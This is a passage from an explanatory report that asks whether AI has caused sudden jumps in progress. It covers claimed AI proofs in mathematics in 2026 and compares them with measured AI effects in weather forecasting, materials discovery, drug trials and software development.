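| Solved by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of 372 |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% of 372 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | 4% of 372 |

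Lean is a computer language for writing proofs so that a machine can check every step. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. By 20 November, the total had grown to 377, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news and commentary. Torres also reports that on 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that nobody had yet run the strictest Lean tests on many of the October results.

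Some of the problems were well known. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), although language models, not mathematicians, produced that ranking. One of these problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard methods give is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson called the day of the release "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for much of her career.

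Mathematicians found both new and familiar ideas in the papers. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new kind of code, which she called "alien craziness". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods.

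The dates on the manuscripts run from at least 23 September to 7 October, so the work took two weeks or more. The release looks like a sudden jump because OpenAI published everything at once. If VibeMathed's count had kept doubling every 1.5 months after July, the rate in early October would have been about 630 a month, making the release's 372 results about 18 days' worth. By number alone, the release was not a jump ahead of the 2026 trend. It stood out for the importance of the problems, but there is no equally good trend for importance.

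### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its subject is the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and look for the values of *s* that make it zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

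A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, then, ignoring smaller factors, the estimate is wrong by at most about

$$x^{\theta}$$

For more than a century, nobody could show that any *θ* below 1 was enough. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", with *θ* at most 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, the proof also rules out real parts below 1/8, so it excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip in total. For *x* = 10²⁴, the bound on the error is about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis. The proof comes with a Lean version, and others have repeated the check, according to Leech and colleagues. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

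The quasi-Riemann proof also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It therefore rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of these functions at real numbers very close to 1. OpenAI also released a separate proof that these zeros don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that such a zero would have made primes behave very strangely but would also have implied other famous results, including that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Andrew Granville, who had spent decades trying to rule these zeros out, found the separate proof more emotional in some ways than the quasi-Riemann result.

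On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean rather than a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. This time, a day was enough to settle the matter. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November after four checks:

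1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already examined this statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step follows from the earlier ones. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, agreed. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false argument.

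Like the cap set bound of 2016, this advance cannot be expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate, because *θ* had stayed at 1 until October. *θ* then fell to 7/8 and, 45 days later, to 1/2.

Alpöge's proof also took far more human effort than most of the October results. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports that it took months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and AI can achieve together than of what AI can do alone.

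### Navier–Stokes and VP versus VNP

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a solution in November.

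The Navier–Stokes problem is less settled than the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, Tao described the written proof of a singularity announced on 20 November as readable but incomplete. OpenAI had earlier announced a singularity result of its own, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's two proofs did not correspond, so checking the Lean proof could not confirm the written one. Alpöge's Riemann proof avoids this mismatch because it exists only in Lean.

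VP versus VNP is a question in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. It compares two sums that look almost the same, both computed from a square table of numbers. The first, called the permanent, uses products of one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column, and adds up all such products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign.

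For a table with 20 rows, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications. VP is the class of polynomials with such a shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. If the permanent had no such shortcut, the two classes would be different.

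On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that two complexity classes are different (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes near-simultaneous proofs of such a separation. Computer scientists had long treated this as a warm-up for P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

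As with the Riemann hypothesis, a weaker AI result came first. OpenAI's October release contained a lower bound on how large a determinant must be to express a permanent, and that bound grew as the cube of *n*. The November proofs imply that the size grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The partial advance came seven weeks before the full result, but both were very sudden by earlier standards.

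### How often AI fails

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao pointed out that little of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability came from controlled tests. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out his four main complaints:

- People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
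- They rarely publish the prompts, so it is unclear how much a skilled mathematician helped.
- It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature on which the model trained.

In the October release, OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, which addresses the first complaint better than earlier announcements did. The success rate was 9 percent, well below the 45 percent that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

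Costs are still uncertain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes OpenAI as saying that finding ten solutions released on 1 August cost roughly $2,000, which is $200 each. That figure leaves out any problems the model failed to solve. For October, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate between $100 and $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. This excludes the quasi-Riemann proof, which OpenAI produced with a different and probably much more expensive procedure.

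Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much people helped with the rest. Even the people involved may not know. In August, Epoch AI had to decide who deserved credit for solving one of the 50 open problems in its expanded FrontierMath set. The problem was to find an equation whose symmetries form a group called M₂₃. One of the solvers said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI credited the humans. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" category, for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve by itself.

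Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to address most of Tao's complaints. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them would deserve publication in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model gets one attempt at each problem and must write a complete proof or disproof of the conjecture in Lean. It can spend up to $300 and 72 hours, with no human help or internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

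GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. At the full budget, each solution would have cost about $10,200, which is within the range estimated for October.

| Model | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google agent, on Erdős statements available in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
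| OpenAI's internal model, October, any result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems, budgets and rules differ. They are also uncertain. Solving 2 of 68 problems, for example, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent. The Google agent's nine statements came from only seven Erdős problems, four of which were unambiguously solved.

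Astra's score of 3 percent probably understates what it can do. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if it must first formalize standard results that Mathlib lacks. Few open problems are ready for this kind of test. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to run their AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410, of which only 1,939 have a statement in Lean.

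AI does much better on ordinary research questions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, which tested AI on ten questions from mathematicians' own work, all with unpublished solutions. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten questions.

Even a low success rate can produce many results, because there are so many open problems to try. The rate can also rise quickly. In the difficulty model described earlier, an AI system that solves 3 percent of the problems would solve about 19 percent after improving by one standard deviation. Adamczewski and Bloom's scores may already be out of date, because the latest AI result they mention is from 1 August, before the October release and the November proofs.

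### How many years of progress?

In December, Damon Binder tried to measure the year's progress in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Binder, who studies risks from AI at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, judges that AI has recently become superhuman at solving open problems. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) relays the main figures. Of the 300 most important problems on Binder's list, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and 7 by people working without AI. Binder estimates that the last six months brought as much progress as about 25 years at the earlier rate.

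That would be 50 times the earlier rate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would speed up research tenfold. If most of the 88 problems were resolved in those six months, Binder's estimate implies that people used to resolve about 3.5 a year.

As a cross-check, people resolved seven of the problems without AI in 2026. At that rate of seven in eleven months, the other 88 would have taken about eleven and a half years. This probably underestimates the years gained, because the list covers the same problems that AI was solving, and the unaided rate may have been unusually high in 2026. It may also be an overestimate, if many mathematicians who would have worked alone had switched to AI. Either way, mathematics advanced by more than a decade in under a year. But the advance came from many separate results, so it is better described as a trend break than as one discontinuity.

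One result from October comes closer to the definition of a discontinuity, because it improved a number that researchers had tracked for decades. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*^*ω* steps. The method taught in schools gives *ω* = 3. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969. By 1990 it had fallen to 2.3755, and by 2024 only to 2.3713. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25.

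| Earlier trend | Fall in *ω* per year | Size of the October result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.0079 | about 13 years |
| 1990 to 2024 | 0.00012 | about 980 years |

The result is more than ten years ahead of either straight line. *ω* can't fall below 2, so it is also reasonable to use a trend in which its distance from 2 shrinks by a constant percentage each year. From 1969 to 2024 that distance fell by about 1.4 percent a year, which puts the new result about 26 years ahead of that trend. If the proof is correct, this is a robust discontinuity, and it is better measured than the advances made by the more famous proofs.

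The new exponent doesn't mean that computers can now multiply tables faster, since methods of this kind usually save time only on tables far too large to use. One October result speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, beyond a limit that had stood since the 1960s. The gain is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, and he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Leech and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the quasi-Riemann proof. It guarantees that certain tests for prime numbers always work, but people already had fast tests that almost never fail.

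### Theorems and understanding

All these counts measure progress by theorems proved, and many mathematicians object to that. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) begins with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." A theorem used to be good evidence of understanding, because people could rarely prove something important without explaining why it was true. A Lean proof that nobody can read establishes that a theorem is true without giving people that explanation.

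David Bessis, a former research mathematician, imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line proof within a year. Alpöge's proof came seven months after he described this scenario and was more than eight times as long as the imagined one. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls the passage in the wake of Alpöge's proof.

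The October papers showed that AI proofs can be hard to learn from. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and she had to ask Astra to assemble the main claims from passages scattered through the text. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs.

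But people can also simplify such proofs quickly. Ben Green of Oxford reworked the Landau–Siegel proof in conversation with Astra, and Tao called the new version "particularly elegant". Several others shortened it with AI's help. By 5 November, a month after the release, Kevin Barreto had a three-page proof that used more elementary methods. The mathematician Bryce Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

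The Riemann proof will take longer to understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with three AI systems, is a guide for human readers. Two days after Alpöge's release, the guide's second draft ran to 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements and relies on the Lean code for their proofs. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

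AI also helps people check each other's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the proof for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

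Mathematicians disagree about whether human understanding will keep up with AI's results. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that AI is already producing beautiful new ideas and that all mathematicians will soon know how it feels to fall behind, which he sees as a reason to have more mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts and that the literature could grow enormously while no community truly understands it. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at mathematics, but presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction.

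Aaronson takes the objection seriously but rejects the conclusion that companies should leave open problems to people. He thinks anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that once mathematicians understand the ideas in the October papers, they will find new uses for them, some practical. If he is right, the benefits depend on how fast people, or other AI systems, can understand the proofs. The Landau–Siegel proof took a month to become short and readable, even with some of the world's best number theorists working on it, and it was one of 372 results.

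## Fields where AI is widely used but no jump has been measured

People talk about chess, proteins and mathematics because something striking happened there, so those fields alone can't show whether AI usually causes sudden jumps. We also need to look at fields that weren't chosen for a striking result, such as weather forecasting, materials science, drug development and software, which all use AI heavily, and at output per hour, which economists track across the whole economy.

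| Field | Metric | Earlier trend | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | How far ahead forecasts are accurate | One more day per decade | A third of a day more at once, and up to a day more for rain |
| Materials | New materials made | No long series | One or two per chemist in five years |
| Drugs | Success rate in phase 2 trials | 29 to 40% | About 40% |
| Software | Releases per developer | No long series | 30% more among AI users |
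| US economy | Output per hour | About 2% growth a year | 2.1% growth in the latest year |

Weather forecasting is a partial exception. AI advanced forecasts of temperature near the ground by roughly ten years' worth of progress in one step, but the gain on the field's main metric was much smaller.

### One more day per decade

A conventional weather forecast uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state, at about half a billion points around the globe. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. This rate applies to forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns about 5 kilometres up. The improvement came from many sources, including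 satellite data, faster computers and better methods of estimating the starting conditions.

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving the equations of atmospheric physics. DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the model beat the most accurate conventional systems of its kind on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, such as wind speed, with a height and a lead time.

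GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), the successor to GraphCast, makes many forecasts instead of one to show how likely different outcomes are. The program takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and a field of random noise, and refines the noise step by step into a plausible state for 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times gives a 15-day forecast, and starting again with different noise gives another. In a test on 2019 weather, a set of 50 forecasts beat the leading conventional set on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets.

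These percentages measure how often AI is ahead, not by how much. A model that was only 1 percent better on every target would be ahead on 100 percent of them. GenCast's largest gains were between 10 and 30 percent, mostly for conditions near the ground and for the first three to five days of the forecast.

### How many years was AI worth?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has unusually good data for measuring any jump caused by AI. It runs an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, and starts both from the same estimate of the current weather. The physics-based model's results show roughly how accurate forecasts would be without AI.

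*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models lead by about a third of a forecast day in predicting pressure patterns high in the atmosphere. If forecasts improve by one day per decade, that lead equals about three years of progress. ECMWF's physics-based model had a similar lead over those of other forecasting centres.

The gain is larger near the ground. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that the physics-based model's error in forecasting temperature five days ahead, at 2 metres above the ground, fell by 25 percent over 30 years. AIFS lowers the error by a further 10 to 15 percent. If the error had been shrinking by a constant percentage each year, a further 10 percent is worth

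$$30 \times \frac{\ln 0.90}{\ln 0.75} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

and 15 percent is worth about 17 years. With a straight-line trend, the range is 9 to 13.5 years.

| Metric | Earlier progress | Lead of AI | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure patterns, about 5 km up | One day per decade | A third of a day | 3 |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | Error down 40% since 1985 | Error 10% lower | 6–8 |
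| Rain and snow | One day per decade (assumed) | Half a day to one day | 5–10 |
| Temperature at 2 m | Error down 25% in 30 years | Error 10–15% lower | 9–17 |

The figure for rain and snow comes from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. Its size in years is the least certain in the table, because the one-day-per-decade rule describes pressure patterns and may not hold for rain and snow.

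Forecasts of near-surface temperature probably made a small jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. The result isn't robust, because the gain amounts to ten years of progress only under some assumptions, and most other metrics fall short. Ordinary methods may also have been about to produce part of the gain. Haiden notes that the German weather service already beats ECMWF's physics-based model on near-surface temperature for the first few days, thanks to automatic tuning, and that ECMWF expects a major improvement from its 2027 upgrade.

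So far, the gain looks more like a one-time improvement than the start of a faster trend. Haiden and colleagues found that AI's lead over the physics-based model tends to shrink unless developers retrain the AI on more recent data. Meanwhile, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes that year's gain in forecast skill as the largest in over a decade and attributes it to upgrades of the conventional forecasting system. Developers are still improving AI models too. DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes a model that uses recent satellite images directly, forecasts hour by hour, and predicts rain and snow significantly better than earlier global models.

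American figures look larger. FOX Weather's *NOAA launches 3 new AI-driven global forecasting models* reports that an AI system at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the agency's older system. A gain that size would take 7.5 to 10 years at the old rate. But ECMWF has long led other centres, so some of NOAA's gain may come from catching up.

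### Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

AI has clearly improved forecasts of where tropical cyclones will go. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September, DeepMind's model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's track forecasts for the second season running. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

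A team at the University at Albany independently tested the model on 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026) reports that the model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every range from one to five days, and matched professional forecasters beyond one day. It was also as reliable as existing tools at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen, and it gave fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, and its performance varied between oceans.

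AIFS has the same weakness with storm strength, and AI models also do worse in other extreme conditions. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, describes a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances* that compared models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese AI models. A likely reason is that AI models learn from past weather, which includes few examples of such extremes. If forecasters rely on AI alone, average accuracy can therefore improve while forecasts for the most dangerous days get worse.

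The largest change was in energy use. AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based model to make a forecast (ECMWF, 2025). That is about ten halvings, so it counts as a jump of at least ten years' progress unless energy use per forecast had already been halving more than once a year. The comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and prepare the data. ECMWF's AI models learn from a reconstruction of past weather that relies on a physics-based model, so they can't yet replace conventional forecasting entirely.

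### A list of crystals

In November 2023 DeepMind published the results of GNoME, an AI system that predicts which arrangements of atoms will form stable crystals. It predicted 2.2 million structures and ranked about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Researchers had catalogued about 20,000 stable crystals through decades of experiments, so this was an enormous jump if a prediction counts as a discovery.

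But a material isn't usable just because a database lists its structure as stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They examined the first 250 entries in a published sample, far fewer than the full list, so their review can't show what share of all the predictions is worthless.

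Some problems are easy to see. Cheetham and Seshadri found that more than 18,000 of the 380,000 predicted compounds, or about 5 percent, contain extremely scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, Nature reports. The chemist Robert Palgrave told 404 Media that most high school students could see that one prediction, H₂O₁₁, looked wrong. Palgrave and three other researchers still thought that using AI to guide the search was promising. DeepMind stands by all the claims in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

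The best evidence in GNoME's favour is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its 380,000 predicted crystals by the time the paper came out. This suggests that many of the predictions are right, but it doesn't show that GNoME sped up anyone's work, since those laboratories hadn't used its list. The 736 are about 0.2 percent of the total, but this low share doesn't show how often the predictions are wrong, because nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals.

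Making crystals is much slower than predicting them. The materials scientist Basita Das says in Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine, that a chemist can produce one or two materials in five years. At that rate, one chemist would need 9,500 to 19,000 years to make just 1 percent of GNoME's 380,000 crystals. A longer list of predictions helps only if it leads chemists to better candidates. Most AI-generated crystals either would never form or have no desirable properties, according to Helix.

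In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that seemed to show AI had already transformed materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, described more than a thousand scientists at a large company. It reported that those with access to an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Articles written before the announcement, and some later ones, still cite these numbers, but the numbers are not evidence of AI's effect on materials research. There is no comparable reliable figure to replace them.

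### Drugs that AI helped to design

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and phase 3 confirms the result in a large group.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which ProMarket compares with a historical norm of about half. But in phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, which ProMarket describes as the ordinary rate for the industry.

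Whether 40 percent is ordinary depends on the baseline. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current industry average of 29 percent, which would make AI's result look good. But it also cites only 10 completed trials. If 4 out of 10 succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether AI-designed drugs work better than other drugs, worse or equally well.

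If the phase 1 advantage is real and phase 2 success rates are unchanged, about 34 of every 100 AI-designed molecules that enter trials would reach phase 3 (85 would pass phase 1, and 40 percent of those would pass phase 2), compared with 20 of every 100 ordinary ones. Companies would waste less money on failures, but the successful drugs would take just as long to test.

More recent data also show no jump across the drug industry. IQVIA, a company that collects data on medicines, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at similar companies (IQVIA, 2026). Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, which IQVIA considered a promising sign in one part of the industry. But success rates for the industry as a whole held steady, and the total time needed to develop a drug rose to match the longest of the past decade.

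As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is in phase 3 trials. Some other candidates have failed. IntuitionLabs reports that the company Schrödinger stopped developing one in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.

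### Amdahl's formula

In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation has a limited effect on the whole. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose it takes three years to find a drug molecule and seven more for trials and approval. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, it takes about 11 days. The whole process still takes just over seven years instead of ten, so it is only about 1.4 times faster. AI does not speed up trials and approval, so they are the bottleneck that limits the overall gain.

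| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, how good the AI is matters far less than how much of the work it covers. Extending AI to more of the work matters most when it already does nearly all of it. If AI covers 90 percent of the work in a field, the field can become at most 10 times faster, but at 99 percent the limit is 100 times. AI could therefore have a modest effect for years, then a sudden large one when it takes over the last slow steps.

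Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up biology tenfold, but Blekhman disputes this in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. According to the formula, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 percent of the work instantly or to speed up more than 90 percent of it.

AI could get around this limit by reducing the amount of work, which Amdahl's formula treats as fixed. If AI chose drugs so well that twice as many succeeded, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug. They could then get more drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before. The phase 2 success rate therefore matters a lot, but unfortunately there is little evidence about it.

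### Writing and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers leave a dated record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, which avoided comparisons with people who might have been using AI privately.

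The study covered three kinds of AI coding tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on assigned tasks alone. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete alone, 140 percent when interactive agents were added, and 180 percent with all three. The gains shrank at each later stage of the development process.

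| Stage | Level with all the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code releases only 1.3 times as much software. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that people still have to review changes, test the product and prepare it for release. Autonomous agents add nothing to the release figure because they can't release software directly.

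Developers may adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using two tools that don't use AI. Developers who adopted the first, a paid GitHub subscription, soon returned to their usual number of commits, while those who adopted the second made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Interactive AI agents had a long-run effect of 109 percent, so busy periods can't explain most of that increase.

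Randomised trials support a more cautious conclusion. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials of early autocomplete at three companies and found that developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In another 2025 trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, experienced developers became 19 percent less productive with agents. The developers in all these trials used much weaker tools than today's.

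To describe the bottleneck, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily extra AI output can make up for limited human effort. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and the estimate was 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which the two matter equally, it implies

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is the stage's output, *X* is the work that arrives from the stage before, and *H* is the human effort added. All three start at 1. If *X* becomes infinite while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to about 1.26. Amdahl's formula is the same equation with −1 in place of −3 and −1/3, and with half the work instant it gives a doubling. By this estimate, the human steps in software limit progress even more than Amdahl's formula would suggest.

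Use of the software rose even less than releases did. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A larger share of new apps never found even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited time to find and try new ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

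Nobody has measured the earlier trend in software well enough to tell whether there was a jump. If releases per developer had been growing by 2 percent a year, a 30 percent rise would equal 13 years of progress. But the rise happened in stages as better tools came out between 2022 and 2025, so it would be a trend break rather than a single discontinuity. The developers in the study adopted their tools before the end of 2025, and the effect was still rising when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November. Models released in 2026 may well have raised it further.

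### More papers without more progress

Counting commits would have greatly exaggerated how much useful software people gained. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make a similar argument about research. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially while progress, by the available measures, has been constant or has slowed. This gap opened long before scientists used AI widely, because universities and funders reward people for publishing a lot.

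Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI could widen the gap between scientists' output and scientific progress. If AI makes papers easier to write, scientists will produce more of them, and important ideas will be harder to find. Researchers may also use AI methods they don't understand well. Kapoor and Narayanan's review of research that used machine learning found errors affecting more than 600 papers. AI could therefore slow science down even if every scientist who uses it gets more done.

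The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, whose title says that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". According to Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, scientists who use AI write more papers, get more citations and win promotion sooner, but research that uses AI covers a narrower range of questions. These are associations, so successful scientists may just be more likely to use AI. A narrower focus may also not be bad if the remaining questions are the important ones.

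Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive as a warning about metrics, since a rise in the number of papers, predicted crystals or new apps is poor evidence of a jump in anything people value. It is less convincing as a forecast that AI will slow science overall. Some of the mathematical results of autumn 2026, more than a year after they wrote, were on problems that experts had considered important for decades, so AI can clearly produce more than extra papers on minor questions.

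### Are the effects just late?

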